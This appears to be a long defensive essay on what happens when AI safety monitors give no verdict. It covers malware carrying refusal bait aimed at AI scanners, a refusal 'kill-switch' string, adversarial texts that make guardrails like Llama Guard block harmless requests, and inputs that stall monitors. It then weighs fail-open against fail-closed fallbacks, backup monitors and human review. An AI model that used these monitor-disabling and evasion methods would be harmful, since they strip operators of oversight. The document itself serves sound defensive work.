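Another group, the Russia-aligned UAC-0099, soon used the idea against a target in Ukraine. ESET's *GuardBreaker* describes a script in which the group hid a request for nuclear weapon instructions in a comment. Markovic (2026) reported the case on 31 August in *Russian hackers plant nuclear weapon prompt in malware*. The comment shows that the attackers expected an AI scanner, but not that they defeated one. ESET also mentions an npm package that repeated a stock phrase tens of thousands of times, apparently to fill the scanner's context window before the scanner reached the malicious code.

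*Ignore all instructions and read this blog* (Fetterman, 2026) gives the broadest figures, covering 84 malware samples collected between January 2025 and July 2026 that all contained text aimed at AI analysis. The best techniques produced the attacker's intended result in about 35% of test runs. That figure includes attempts to fool the model, such as a comment that the script only generates prime numbers, so it isn't a success rate for refusal bait. Fetterman points out that the text must be readable to work, so defenders can always detect it. However, they still have to recognise it, and an attacker can reword it.

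### The reserved test string

Anthropic once documented a reserved string of characters that reliably made Claude's interface return a refusal. Programs that use Claude have to handle replies that stop partway, and the string let developers test this without writing a dangerous prompt.

Frichette, in *[Deprecated] Claude Magic String Denial of Service*, explains that the string also worked if an attacker put it in a form field, a log, a support ticket or any document that a program later included in Claude's input. A customer of a shared service could also put it in their own sessions to escape an automated compliance check.

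Olejnik, in *Hard-stopping AI agent pipelines with prompt-level kill switches*, considers an automated assessment in which a company has Claude check source code and choose which tools to run on it. If a comment in the code contained the kill-switch string, the call could end before Claude chose any tool, and none of the checks would run. The record could still look like a completed assessment unless the controlling program treated the stop as an error.

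The fault could also outlast the message that caused it. Chat programs usually resend the saved conversation to the model with every new message, so once the string was in that history, the model refused every later call until somebody removed the entry.

Frichette reports that Anthropic had patched this behaviour by May 2026 and that the string no longer works. Anthropic's current page on refusals lists no test string. But a turn that triggers a refusal will still cause more refusals if it stays in the saved history, so Anthropic tells developers to remove or rephrase that turn, or clear the conversation, after any refusal by its filter.

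That advice suits a chatbot better than a monitor. Suppose an agent in the hypothetical service takes 50 actions, and on the fifth it opens a file containing refusal bait. If the judge reads the agent's whole history each time, it could refuse to review any of the remaining 45 actions. Clearing the history would get the judge working again, but it would also remove the evidence of what the agent had done. It is better to cut only the passage that caused the refusal, mark the gap, and keep the original for another check.

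### Making safeguards block harmless requests

An attacker can also make a safeguard reject legitimate requests. Zhang, Xiong and Mao (2025) studied this in *LLM Safeguard Is a Double-Edged Sword*. In their main scenario, the attacker changes a template on a user's computer so that it adds a short text to everything the user sends. The researchers ran automated searches for texts that would make a safeguard reject harmless questions, programming tasks and mathematics problems. The table shows the share of these requests that each safeguard rejected.

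| Safeguard | Attacker's access | Text at the end | Text at a random position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | Full access to the model | 98.8% | 83.5% |
| Llama Guard 3 | Queries only | 85.1% | 51.3% |
| GPT-3.5 | Queries only | 52.7% | 15.5% |
| GPT-4o | Queries only | 15.5% | 12.0% |

With full access to Llama Guard 3, the search found texts of about 30 characters that made the monitor block 97.4% of harmless requests. These texts contained only English words and didn't need to look strange or openly harmful. The first version of Llama Guard was less vulnerable, especially to text at a random position, which made it block 53.5% of harmless requests.

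Texts built for Llama Guard 3 also blocked 65.8% of harmless requests on Llama Guard 2, but only 0.7% on GPT-4o. Zhang, Xiong and Mao suggest that the rate was lower on GPT-4o because it reasons before it answers. They didn't test this explanation, and GPT-4o isn't a reasoning model in the sense used here. After they trained GPT-3.5 on a few poisoned examples, it refused 57.4% of harmless requests, or 77.8% when the request contained a chosen trigger sentence. The figures for GPT-4o were 2.3% and 12.5%.

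All of these models are now old, so the rates are mainly of historical interest, but the attack may still be hard to defend against. The researchers tried two existing defences on the open safeguards. Both reduced the attack's success, but even when there was no attack, they left the safeguards catching fewer than 30% of unsafe requests and blocking more than 10% of harmless ones.

A guardrail that blocks almost everything containing a certain text counts as disabled under the definition used here. The immediate harm is lost service. If an attacker got such a text into a template used for 5% of the hypothetical service's actions, a guardrail that blocked 98.8% of them would stop about 4,940 actions a day. The operator might then be tempted to switch the guardrail off, which would let harmful actions through as well.

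*Hoist with His Own Petard* (2025) applies the same idea to chatbots that look up documents. It notes that a dangerous request buried in a retrieved document may have no effect, because the model can ignore it and answer the user's question. To make the model itself refuse, the attacker also has to draw its attention to the request. The attacker doesn't need to do this to trigger a provider's filter that checks the whole input.

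Checking more types of input makes this kind of attack easier. *0%, 45%, or 99%* (2026) found that a guardrail that also reads images closed a gap in the tested models' protection, but refused more harmless requests. The paper warns that an attacker who can't get a harmful answer may still make the system refuse ordinary requests.

### What to do with a refusal

The calling program should record a refusal as a missing verdict, along with the provider's category if there is one. Olejnik recommends labelling the item "assessment incomplete". The program should also count refusals separately from errors and blocks, so that an operator can see when refusals increase.

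The item then needs a check that can't refuse. Cohen suggests static analysis (examining the code without running it), a sandbox or a person. In the Shai-Hulud package, simple rules could have found three warning signs:

- a package that supposedly contained only type definitions ran a script during installation;
- a file at the top level unpacked and ran a scrambled string;
- the package required Bun, a program for running JavaScript, for no apparent reason.

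A rule of this kind gives the same result regardless of the text around the code. It can miss new kinds of attack, so it doesn't fully replace the judge, but it can run on every package, not only those the judge refuses.

Another language model may also be able to finish the job. Anthropic offers an automatic retry for requests that its filters decline, in which the interface sends the request to a model that Anthropic recommends for that category of refusal. This is a general feature and not a response to the Shai-Hulud case. For a monitor, it has several limits:

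- Some categories have no recommended model, so the refusal stands.
- The second model may refuse too.
- If the second model is overloaded or has reached its rate limit, the program receives the original refusal. An attacker who sends a lot of bait might be able to cause this.
- The second model may be less capable. For about an hour after a retry, the interface may also send later requests in the same conversation straight to it.

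If an operator retries with a second model when the first refuses, an attacker who can trigger refusals has some control over which model judges the agent. The operator should therefore measure the second model's accuracy as carefully as the first's and log which model gave each verdict.

Cohen also advises operators to put the file in a clearly marked block and tell the model that everything inside is material to analyse. This may prevent some refusals by the model itself, but it is less likely to help against a provider's filter, which, as Cohen explains, reacts to dangerous text anywhere in the input. Removing comments before the scan would have hidden the Hades bait from the model, but an attacker could move the text into a part of the program that the scanner has to read.

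The monitor should receive each item in a separate request. If the hypothetical service saved money by sending its judge 100 actions at a time, bait in one of them could make the judge refuse the whole request, leaving all 100 without a verdict.

The bait is also evidence. A file rarely has an innocent reason to contain instructions aimed at whatever model is analysing it, and Fetterman and colleagues at the security group Cisco Talos search for such text to find new malware. Suppose that 5 of the 10 harmful actions in the hypothetical service contain bait, and that 15 harmless actions a day contain similar text, perhaps because a security team is reading reports about Shai-Hulud. An action with bait then has a

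5 / (5 + 15) = 25%

chance of being harmful, compared with 0.01% for an average action. That is a strong reason to look closely, but three out of four such actions would still be harmless. If the service blocked them all automatically, an attacker could also plant bait in other people's files to stop their work. A refusal without visible bait is weaker evidence, since models also refuse ordinary security work.

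### Special access for defenders

A provider could reduce refusals by relaxing its filters for organisations whose identity and purpose it has checked. The case for this is that refusals burden defenders more than attackers. Campbell and colleagues argue that attackers can choose models without safety training, while defenders usually have to use restricted ones. A person can reword a request after a refusal, but an automated monitor may fail.

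Telling the model in the prompt that the work is authorised is a poor substitute. In the same study, models refused 21.8% of requests that mentioned authorisation and 11.6% of those that didn't. When the researchers removed the mention from the first group, the rate fell to 13.7%. The models may have learned to associate such claims with attackers, who often make them. A permission attached to the defender's account would avoid this problem, because the provider could verify it and an attacker couldn't fake it with text in a file.

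The attacker chooses the subject of the bait, so permission to analyse malware may not prevent a refusal. The text in the Hades packages contained requests about biological and nuclear weapons, and Anthropic's filters treat biology and cybersecurity as separate categories. A provider would probably keep the biology filter in place for a company that only scans software, and has good reason to. Even with relaxed filters, the model may still refuse because of its training. Relaxing the filters would also give a less restricted model to anyone who stole the defender's account.

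Some models have no such filter. According to longform.social, a weak source, Claude Mythos 5 lacks these classifiers, and Anthropic doesn't list it among the models that have them. An operator can also run an open model on its own computers. Cisco Talos' *The story behind the intelligence* suggests sending refused prompts to an "unconstrained local model", and the local Qwen model in JFrog's tests read the malware to the end. A local model protects the operator from changes in a provider's filters, but an attacker can study an open model to look for inputs that slow or fool it.

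Cisco Talos recommends that security teams start by measuring how often their AI tools refuse. An operator could judge whether special access is worth having by running the same files with and without it, including bait on several subjects as well as ordinary malware.

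## Choosing between blocking and allowing when there is no verdict

After a program records a monitor's refusal, timeout or other failure as MISSING, it still has to handle the action the monitor was checking. The simplest fallbacks are to block the action or allow it. Each is right for some actions, and an attacker can exploit either one.

### The case for blocking

In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), Saltzer and Schroeder set out eight principles for controlling who can read or change information on a shared computer. Under the principle of "fail-safe defaults", which they credit to E. Glaser, designers should "base access decisions on permission rather than exclusion", so that the system refuses access unless it finds a reason to grant it.

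Their argument depends on which mistakes people notice. If a program grants access only when it finds a permission, a fault usually makes it refuse somebody who should get in, and that person complains. Faults are harder to notice in a program that refuses access only when it finds an objection, because they usually let somebody in and nobody complains. The word search described earlier is the second kind of program. It blocked an upload only if it found "unsafe", so its faults look like approvals.

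Saltzer and Schroeder also wanted the system to check every access, including during start-up, recovery, shutdown and maintenance. A monitor outage is one of these periods. If actions go ahead during outages, an attacker who can cause one can choose when to act unchecked.

Failing closed, which means blocking an action when the monitor gives no verdict, removes one motive for disabling the monitor. A thief who wants a customer file gains nothing by disabling the monitor if the upload is then blocked. The attack is still useful to someone who wants to halt the service.

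The argument about complaints is weaker for AI agents. A person whose access fails will usually report it, but a blocked agent may try another route or give up, and its user may not find out for hours. An operator who blocks when there is no verdict therefore needs an alert for those blocks.

Saltzer and Schroeder described their principles as warnings rather than absolute rules, so a design that breaks one needs careful review but may still be sound. They also counted "denial of use", in which an intruder stops legitimate users from working, as a security violation alongside theft and tampering. By that standard, a system that anyone can halt with a planted sentence isn't secure, even if it leaks no data.

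### The case for allowing

Blocking an action can do more harm than allowing it. Suppose a hospital uses an agent to forward urgent test results to the nurse on duty, and a monitor checks each message for private details about other patients. If the monitor times out at night and the program blocks the message, the hospital avoids a small privacy risk but creates a serious medical one, because a patient may wait hours for treatment.

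Lost service is a more common problem with blocking. In the Cloudflare outage described earlier, the newer proxy stopped delivering pages because it couldn't compute a bot score. Cloudflare (2025) also reported a second outage, on 5 December, which affected 28% of the applications behind its network for about 25 minutes. The company decided to replace what it called "incorrectly applied hard-fail logic". If a configuration file is corrupt or too large, the new software logs the error, then returns to a known good state or passes traffic without a score.

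Google reached a similar conclusion after an outage in June 2025. According to ITPro's *Google pins weekend outage on "unexercised" feature*, a policy with blank fields repeatedly crashed Service Control, a program that checks requests against customers' quotas. In an incident report reposted by Ventrata, a Google customer, Google promised to isolate the program's functions and make them fail open, so that requests would still go through if a check failed.

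Both decisions make sense for what these checks protect. A website without bot scores admits some unwanted bots for an hour or two, and some customers use more than their share when quotas aren't checked, but stopping all traffic hurts everyone. Both outages were accidents, so there was no reason to think requests were more harmful than usual while the checks were down. If attackers could crash the bot detector whenever they liked, allowing traffic without a score would give them a way in.

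By May 2026, Cloudflare had changed its software to fall back on the last configuration that worked, which the company calls "fail stale". Where that isn't possible, each product fails open or closed, depending on whether reduced service is better than none.

The operator of an AI monitor can keep the previous model, prompt and settings ready to run, so that a faulty update causes few missing verdicts. This doesn't help if an attacker's input disables the old version too. The operator also shouldn't reuse old verdicts, because an "allow" for yesterday's upload is no evidence that today's is safe. Saltzer and Schroeder recommended being sceptical of any proposal to save time by remembering the result of an earlier check.

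A fail-closed system also needs a way to restore service when the monitor is broken. After the November outage, Cloudflare planned more global "kill switches" so its engineers could turn off faulty features. For a guardrail, such a switch is a deliberate fail-open path, so the operator should restrict who can use it, log each use and have the override expire automatically.

Neither default works well when an attacker causes the missing verdicts. In June 2026, Zhou and colleagues found that when a guardrail timed out, allowing by default let a payment and other actions go ahead unreviewed. Blocking by default disrupted much legitimate work, stopping 34 of 55 actions.

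### A rule for comparing the two

An operator can compare blocking and allowing by estimating the average loss from each. Let *p* be the chance that an action is harmful, given that its verdict is missing. Let *L* be the loss from allowing a harmful action, and *C* the loss from blocking a harmless one.

Allowing the action costs *p* × *L* on average, and blocking it costs (1 − *p*) × *C*. Blocking is therefore better when

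*p* × *L* > (1 − *p*) × *C*,

or, dividing both sides by *p* × *C*, when

*L* / *C* > (1 − *p*) / *p*.

If the monitor in the hypothetical service fails at random on 0.2% of actions, it gives no verdict on about 200 harmless actions a day and one harmful action every 50 days. The probability *p* that an action without a verdict is harmful is then 0.01%, the same as for any other action. Blocking is worthwhile only if a harmful action would cost more than about 10,000 times as much as a wrong block. If a wrong block costs $5 in lost work, a harmful action would have to cost more than about $50,000.

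Now suppose that an attacker disables the monitor on six of the ten harmful actions. There are 206 missing verdicts, six of them on harmful actions, so

*p* = 6 / 206 ≈ 2.9%.

The service should now block if the loss is more than 200 / 6 ≈ 33 times the cost of a wrong block, or $167 in this example. The ratio that justifies blocking has fallen about 300-fold, although missing verdicts have risen only from 200 to 206, because a missing verdict is now evidence that the action is harmful, which it wasn't before.

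The table adds two variations on this attack.

| Situation | Harmless actions without a verdict | Harmful actions without a verdict | *p* | Block if *L* / *C* is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random failures | 200 | 0.02 | 0.01% | 10,000 |
| Attacker disables the monitor on six harmful actions | 200 | 6 | 2.9% | 33 |
| Attacker also disables it on 2,000 harmless actions | 2,200 | 6 | 0.27% | 367 |
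| Same attack as in the second row, counting only failures on a healthy server | 50 | 6 | 10.7% | 8 |

An attacker can dilute the evidence by planting disabling text in files that many harmless agents read. With 2,000 extra missing verdicts, the rule allows actions it would otherwise have blocked. The operator can counter this by dividing missing verdicts into groups with different values of *p*. In the last row, 150 of the 200 harmless failures come from a general server fault, and the other 50 are refusals and timeouts on a working server. All six harmful actions are in the smaller group, so it needs a stricter fallback.

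An attacker may also cause a server fault, though. In the experiments by Li and colleagues described earlier, a small number of chosen inputs overloaded whole servers. If an action gets no verdict during an unexplained overload, the operator should treat that as a suspicious failure.

Estimating *p* is difficult because nobody tells the operator which actions were harmful. People could review a random sample of the actions that got no verdict. If they find nothing harmful among 300, a common statistical rule of thumb puts the true share below 3 / 300, or 1%, with 95% confidence. At 1%, the service should still block any action whose possible loss is more than 99 times the loss from a wrong block, so even a clean sample of this size can't justify allowing high-stakes actions.

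*p* also depends on the policy. Suppose a service blocks actions that have no verdict and finds that almost none of them are harmful. Attackers may have stayed away because disabling the monitor gained them nothing. If the operator then switches to allowing these actions, attackers will have a reason to disable the monitor, and *p* will rise. For actions an attacker would want to perform, it is safer to use the value of *p* expected under attack.

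### Retries, fixed rules and reduced permissions

An operator can delay choosing between allowing and blocking. *Trust Is Not a Score* (Zabolotnii, 2026) describes a "runtime assurance contract", a set of rules for what an agent may do as evidence comes in. Each mandatory check returns pass, fail or unknown, and an unknown result blocks the action as a failure does. The system can then retry, switch to another component, ask a person, hold the action or stop.

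A retry takes the least effort of these. It fixes temporary faults such as a dropped connection and helps separate accidents from attacks. Suppose that 180 of the 200 harmless failures in the hypothetical service clear up on a second attempt, while the monitor fails again on all six harmful actions. That leaves 26 missing verdicts, and *p* rises from 2.9% to 23%. The operator should now block if the loss from allowing a harmful action is more than about three times the loss from a wrong block.

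An input that uses up the whole time limit will do so again on each retry. A reasoning judge may also answer the same question differently each time, so every retry gives the attacker another chance of a mistaken "allow". Zabolotnii gives each proposed action a limited number of retries. Once they run out, the system can only ask a person, hold the action or stop.

Fixed rules can settle some actions without a model. They might allow an agent to edit files in its own project folder and forbid it to send data to an unknown address. These rules work regardless of the text around the action, but they can't take intent into account, so they may not settle whether an agent can upload a customer file to a known partner. When no rule permits an action, the program should move to the next fallback instead of allowing the action by default.

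*AuthGuard-R* (Chepuri and Srivastava, 2026) tested fixed rules as a check on robots directed by a language model. A human operator signs a mission that lists the permitted actions, objects and places, and ordinary code checks every proposed action against it. In 240 trials, attackers got the models to propose an unauthorised action 109 times, and the code rejected all 109.

Even so, an early version accepted an unnecessary return to base, because the mission allowed the robot to return but left out the condition that its battery must be low. Once the researchers added the condition, the code rejected the same action.

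Reducing the agent's permissions changes *L* instead of *p*. After a missing verdict, the service could cut the agent's network access, make its files read-only or lower its spending limit. The agent can then continue the harmless parts of its task, and an undetected attack can do less damage. Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of "least privilege", which gives each program only the access its job requires, makes this easier because the agent has fewer permissions to remove. The restriction should last as long as the suspect text stays in the agent's history, since that text could also disable the monitor on later actions.

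Delay suits actions that are not urgent. A monthly report can sit in a queue until the monitor recovers, and an email program can hold a message for ten minutes in case a late verdict arrives. Waiting usually does more harm the longer it lasts, and an action held indefinitely is in effect blocked, even though nobody decided to block it. Each held action therefore needs a deadline and a decision that applies if no verdict has arrived by then.

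### Adding a backup monitor

A backup monitor can judge the actions on which the main monitor fails. Its value depends on whether the same inputs disable both.

Suppose the hypothetical service sends the 206 actions that have no verdict to a backup monitor. The backup gives no verdict on 5% of the harmless actions it receives. When it does give a verdict, it catches 95% of harmful actions and wrongly blocks 2% of harmless ones. The table compares two cases. In the first, the backup's failures are independent of the main monitor's, so it also gives no verdict on 5% of the harmful actions. In the second, the attacker's text disables the backup on five of the six harmful actions, and the backup gives a verdict on the other one.

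| Result per day | Independent failures | Shared failures |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful actions that the backup judges | 5.7 | 1 |
| Harmful actions that it blocks | 5.4 | 0.95 |
| Harmful actions with no verdict from either monitor | 0.3 | 5 |
| Harmless actions with no verdict from either monitor | 10 | 10 |
| Share of these unjudged actions that is harmful | 2.9% | 33% |
| Total harmful actions caught if unjudged actions go ahead | 9.2 | 4.75 |
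| Total caught if a person judges them all correctly | 9.5 | 9.75 |

Both totals include the 3.8 harmful actions that the main monitor catches. With independent failures, the backup restores nearly all the lost protection, and only about ten actions a day reach a person. With shared failures, the backup raises the total only from 3.8 to 4.75 if unjudged actions go ahead. About 15 actions reach a person, a third of them harmful.

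An operator who looked only at ordinary traffic would badly underestimate this risk. In ordinary traffic, the main monitor fails on 0.2% of actions and the backup fails on 5% of those, so both fail on one action in 10,000. Under the shared attack, both fail on half of all harmful actions.

The final fallback matters most when the monitor and its backup fail together. Suppose each harmful action that goes ahead costs $1,000 and each wrong block costs $5. The table gives the daily cost of the 206 missing verdicts, excluding the cost of running the backup.

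| Fallback | Independent failures | Shared failures |
|---|---|---|
| Allow everything | $6,000 | $6,000 |
| Block everything | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Ask the backup, then allow | $604 | $5,069 |
| Ask the backup, then block | $354 | $119 |

Shared failures make the backup nearly worthless if the last step is to allow, but they don't help the attacker if the last step is to block. In that case, fewer harmful actions get through when failures are shared, because blocking stops all the harmful actions that the backup can't judge, whereas the backup passes 5% of those it does judge.

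The evidence suggests that different models share some failures. Random text may disturb different models on different items, but the slowdown attack that Zhou and colleagues designed for guardrails worked on models from several companies. A second reasoning judge from another supplier may therefore give little protection against slowdown.

A different kind of monitor makes a better backup. A small classifier may judge complex actions less accurately, but it is likely to answer when a reasoning judge stalls or refuses. Fixed rules differ even more from a reasoning judge. The two monitors should also share as little supporting software as possible, because one fault in a shared parser, server or provider's safety filter can disable both. Saltzer and Schroeder, for other reasons, similarly advised designers to minimise the mechanisms that all users depend on.

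The operator can also require both monitors to approve every action. Saltzer and Schroeder called this arrangement "separation of privilege" and compared it to a bank deposit box that needs two keys, so that no single accident or deception opens it. An attacker then has to fool both monitors, and disabling either one only blocks the action. But every action needs two checks, and a failure in either monitor stops harmless work. The arrangement may be worthwhile for payments, but not for reading files.

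Averaging the monitors' scores would weaken the monitoring. If one monitor gives no score and the program counts this as zero, the missing verdict lowers the apparent risk. Using constructed faults in a programming agent's work, Zabolotnii compared an adjustable score with a strict rule that every mandatory check must pass. With example settings from published work, the score let through 56 of the 63 faults that should have been blocked. When Zabolotnii adjusted the settings using the correct answers, the score matched the strict rule in every case.

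A model from another company then wrote new test cases without seeing the checks. The strict rule let through 35 of the 79 faults in this set because no check covered them, and failing closed only protects against checks that break. The adjusted score did no better.

### What a person can review

Human review works well for a small number of difficult cases. In the example with shared failures, a person would review 15 actions a day and catch the five harmful ones that both monitors missed. At three minutes per action, this would take 45 minutes.

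An attacker can flood this queue. If planted text disables both monitors on another 2,000 harmless actions, the queue grows to 2,015 actions, about 100 hours of work. One reviewer can handle 160 in an eight-hour day, or 8% of them. A reviewer who takes them in random order will see, on average, 0.4 of the five harmful actions that day. If the rest go ahead when their deadline passes, an average of 4.6 harmful actions get through. If the rest are stopped, the service loses about 1,850 harmless actions.

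The reviewer could clear the whole queue of 2,015 actions in a working day by spending 15 seconds on each. But approval fatigue would probably make many of the decisions worthless, even though the log would show that a person had reviewed every action.

Several measures make a flood less damaging:

- The program can group actions that contain the same suspect text. If 2,000 of them come from one planted file, the reviewer can quarantine the file and deal with them together.
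- It can put the actions with the largest possible loss at the top of the queue.
- It can limit how many places in the queue one user, agent or document can take, so that other people's actions still get a review.
- It can raise an alarm when the queue grows faster than reviewers can clear it.

Under Zabolotnii's contract, human review is available only if a qualified person can finish it before the deadline. If nobody can, the system holds the action or stops, and never approves it automatically. An approval applies only to the exact version the reviewer saw. If the agent changes the upload's contents or destination afterwards, it needs a new approval. Without this rule, an attacker could get a harmless upload approved and then replace the file.

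Chepuri and Srivastava require more approvals for riskier actions. One operator can authorise a robot to move along a public corridor. Entering a restricted area may also require a supervisor's approval, and disabling a safety device may require approval from several people. They expect that waiting for these approvals could take longer than all the computer checks, so this approach works only where the action can be delayed.

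### Reversible and irreversible actions

How easily someone can undo an action often matters more than how suspicious it looks. An agent's edit to a file is easy to reverse if earlier versions were saved, but nobody can recall a customer file after an outsider has copied it.

Reversing an action also depends on noticing the damage in time. Suppose that a harmful edit costs $20 to undo if somebody notices it before it causes trouble, and $1,000 otherwise. If people notice 90% of such edits in time, the average loss is

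0.9 × 20 + 0.1 × 1,000 = $118.

If people notice only 20% of harmful edits, the loss is $804. In the hypothetical service under attack, blocking is better when the loss exceeds $167. The service should therefore allow the edit if people notice most harmful edits and block it otherwise, even though the undo function is the same in both cases.

Saltzer and Schroeder discussed a similar idea, "compromise recording", and compared it to a strong padlock on a flimsy cabinet. A thief can get in, but the next user will see the damage. They noted that computers rarely offer such clear evidence, because a clever attacker can undo the signs of tampering. An operator who plans to allow actions and check them later should keep the log and the saved versions where the agent can't change them. The conceptual design in *Countermind* (Schwarz, 2025) goes further and blocks a request if the system can't write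 its log entry.

The table suggests a fallback for several kinds of action.

| Action | What makes it risky | If no verdict arrives |
|---|---|---|
| Editing a file with saved earlier versions | Damage may go unnoticed | Allow it, log it and check it later |
| Uploading a customer file | Nobody can recall the data | Hold it, try other checks, then block it |
| Making a large payment or deleting the only backup | The loss is large and permanent | Block it until a named person approves |
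| Sending an urgent alert to a nurse | Waiting may harm a patient | Send it marked as unchecked, and tell a person |
| Moving a robot arm | Both moving and stopping may injure someone | Switch to an approved emergency action |

For the customer upload, a full fallback order could look like this:

1. Retry once, if enough time remains.
2. Apply the fixed rules. Block the upload if a rule forbids it, and allow it only if a rule specifically permits it.
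3. Ask a backup monitor of a different kind.
4. Hold the upload and cut the agent's network access while it continues with other work.
5. Ask a person and set a deadline.
6. Block the upload if the deadline passes.

All these steps have to fit within the time the action can wait. For an urgent alert, the program might retry the monitor once and then send the alert if there is still no verdict. The operator should also judge an agent's actions together, because fifty small edits that are each easy to reverse might prepare a public software release that is hard to reverse.

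### Stopping in a safe state

Blocking an action in software usually leaves things as they were. But stopping a moving machine is itself an action and may be dangerous, for example when a robot freezes while pressing on somebody's arm.

Chepuri and Srivastava's robot design treats ordinary and emergency actions differently. Ordinary actions fail closed, so the robot doesn't carry them out if a signature is invalid, its position data is out of date or the checking program crashes. A small set of emergency actions stays available under separate rules, which let the robot stop moving, release a dangerous force, return to a marked safe position or call for help.

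The design also requires every command to pass through the checking program before reaching the motors. Otherwise, a crash could leave the language model connected directly to the robot, making the system fail open instead of closed.

The 240 attack trials tested whether the code rejected unauthorised missions. They didn't test the emergency actions, which an attacker could also misuse. A false warning on a sign could make a robot stop repeatedly. The early fault that let a robot return to base without a low battery shows how easily the code can wrongly allow an action that looks safe. Each emergency action therefore needs narrow conditions, based on sensors that the attacker can't control.

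Industrial plants often can't stop instantly. In *Safety-Gated Agentic Supervisory Control on a Coupled Distillation Benchmark* (Rosenthal, 2026), a language model chose new targets every five minutes for a simulated distillation column, which separates a mixture of liquids. Before each change, a checking program simulated the next 30 minutes and compared the result with nine safety limits. If the simulation broke a limit or failed to finish, ordinary controllers kept running the column with the last targets that had passed.

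When the model in Rosenthal's system uses up its attempts to correct an invalid proposal, the program repeats the last accepted target. This works because the plant can usually continue safely for a while without a new one. If there is no accepted target yet, the program stops with an error instead of using a default.

Rosenthal also found that a strict check can make normal operation impossible. Of 590 interventions in one set of tests, 534 happened where the plant's required product quality lay exactly on a safety limit. There, the check could block a plant that was running normally. But the check also corrected 318 harmful proposals, so removing it would have been dangerous. The better remedy was to design the quality target, the safety limits and the blocking rule together.

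### What law and standards require

Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring or access to credit, to be accurate, robust and secure. They must be as resilient as possible to errors and faults, which providers may achieve through redundancy, including backup or fail-safe plans. The Act doesn't specify whether a system should block or allow an action when a check fails, so the provider has to make that choice and be able to defend it.

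Article 15 also requires protection against outsiders who exploit weaknesses to change a system's use, outputs or performance. Its examples include inputs that cause a model to make a mistake, but not inputs that stop a monitor from answering, although these also affect performance. The article covers a programming agent's guardrail only if the guardrail is part of a high-risk system.

The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the start date for these duties for most high-risk systems. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed delaying them, to December 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Providers should check the Act's current text for the date that applies to them.

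NIST's catalogue of security controls, Special Publication 800-53, is more specific. It is now in its fifth revision, which NIST updated in August 2025. US federal agencies must apply the controls that match a system's risk level, while most private companies can choose whether to use them. Four controls are relevant to missing verdicts:

| Control | What it requires |
|---|---|
| SC-24, "Fail in Known State" | The organisation names the failures it is concerned about, the state the system must enter after each one and the information it must preserve |
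| SC-7(18), "Fail Secure" | A device that guards a network boundary must not leave the system insecure when it fails |
| SI-17, "Fail-Safe Procedures" | The organisation defines steps to follow after particular failures, such as alerting an operator |
| CP-12, "Safe Mode" | The system enters a restricted mode under conditions that the organisation defines |

SC-24 and SC-7(18) belong to NIST's standard set for high-impact federal systems, and the other two controls are optional additions. SC-24 requires a system to fail in a known state, which isn't necessarily a blocked one. A hospital could therefore satisfy it with a system that sends urgent alerts unchecked, provided the hospital had chosen that state in advance and kept the required records. SC-7(18) is stricter, and a guardrail that controls what data leaves a network would have a similar role to the devices SC-7(18) covers.

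## Limiting what one input can cost

Any fallback works better when few actions need it. Operators can reduce the number of missing verdicts by limiting how much of a monitor's time and memory one input can use, though every such limit reduces accuracy or speed, or requires more hardware.

### How one slow review delays the rest

A monitor usually serves many agents, so an action may have to wait while the monitor reviews others. The Pollaczek–Khinchine formula, a standard result in queueing theory, gives the average wait before a review starts:

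mean wait = λE[S²] / (2(1 − ρ)).

Here λ is the average number of actions that arrive per second, S is the time one review takes, and E[S²] is the average of the squared review times. The share of time the monitor is busy, ρ, equals λ times the average review time and must stay below 1. *A Queueing Theoretic Perspective on Low-Latency LLM Inference with Variable Token Length* (Yang, Jiao and Xu, 2024) uses this formula to study delays in language models. The formula assumes that actions arrive at random and that a single server handles them one at a time, in order of arrival.

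Suppose that the monitor in the hypothetical service receives one action a second and takes 0.5 seconds to review each. Then ρ is 0.5, and the average wait is

1 × 0.25 / (2 × 0.5) = 0.25 seconds.

The table shows what happens if 1% of the inputs take 30 seconds instead, and if the operator then stops any review that reaches 3 seconds.

| Situation | Average review time (also ρ) | E[S²] | Mean wait |
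|---|---|---|---|
| Every review takes 0.5 s | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 s |
| 1% of reviews take 30 s | 0.795 | 9.25 | 22.6 s |
| A cap stops those reviews at 3 s | 0.525 | 0.34 | 0.36 s |

The slow inputs add only 59% to the monitor's work but make everyone wait 90 times as long. The formula for waiting time squares each review time, so one 30-second review counts as much as 3,600 ordinary ones.

Many harmless actions would then get no verdict either. The monitor spends a quarter of its time on reviews that still have more than five seconds to run, so at least a quarter of all actions wait more than five seconds. If the calling program times out after five seconds while the server keeps working through its queue, 1,000 slow inputs a day cause at least 25,000 missing verdicts. Once slow inputs reach 1.7% of the total, ρ reaches 1 and the queue grows without limit.

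Real servers process several requests together, which reduces the effect of a slow review. Yang and colleagues could fit up to 49 requests of 1,280 tokens each on one GPU with a small Llama model. A slow review on such a server would take up one of 49 places rather than the whole machine. But attackers can choose when to send their inputs, and a burst of slow ones could fill all the places at once.

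### Capping the length of a review

Yang and colleagues found that limiting the output of a very small share of requests can greatly shorten the average wait, as the 3-second cap does in the example above.

But the capped inputs still have no verdict, so the fallback applies to all of them. In the hypothetical service, that is about 1,000 actions a day, five times the usual number of missing verdicts.

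A token cap is also worse for a monitor than for a chatbot. Yang and colleagues assume that a user who needs 1,000 tokens and receives 800 gets 80% of the answer's value. But a monitor that writes its verdict last is useless if the cap stops it after 800 tokens of analysis, because it never gives a verdict.

A monitor that rejects inputs over its length limit returns no verdict on them, while one that shortens them may remove the evidence it needs. For example, Claude Code users can set boundaries in conversation, such as telling the agent not to push code. Anthropic warns that its classifier can lose such a boundary if compaction, which shortens a long conversation, removes the message that stated it. For a firm guarantee, Anthropic recommends a fixed rule that denies the action.

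The operator can also split a long input and check each part separately. This keeps each review short but hides connections between the parts. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes attacks on Anthropic's earlier safeguards that scattered a harmful request across the functions of a program and told the model to reassemble it. A monitor that checked one function at a time would probably find nothing wrong.

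### Asking for the verdict first

A judge can write "allow" or "block" as its first token and give its explanation afterwards. At the speeds assumed earlier, the verdict on a 2,000-token input would arrive after 420 milliseconds instead of 6.4 seconds. The calling program would already have the verdict even if the explanation then ran on until it reached a limit.

This works only if the program reads the output as it arrives and the model doesn't write hidden reasoning first. The server should also cap the explanation's length or generate it later, because a long one would still delay the rest of the queue.

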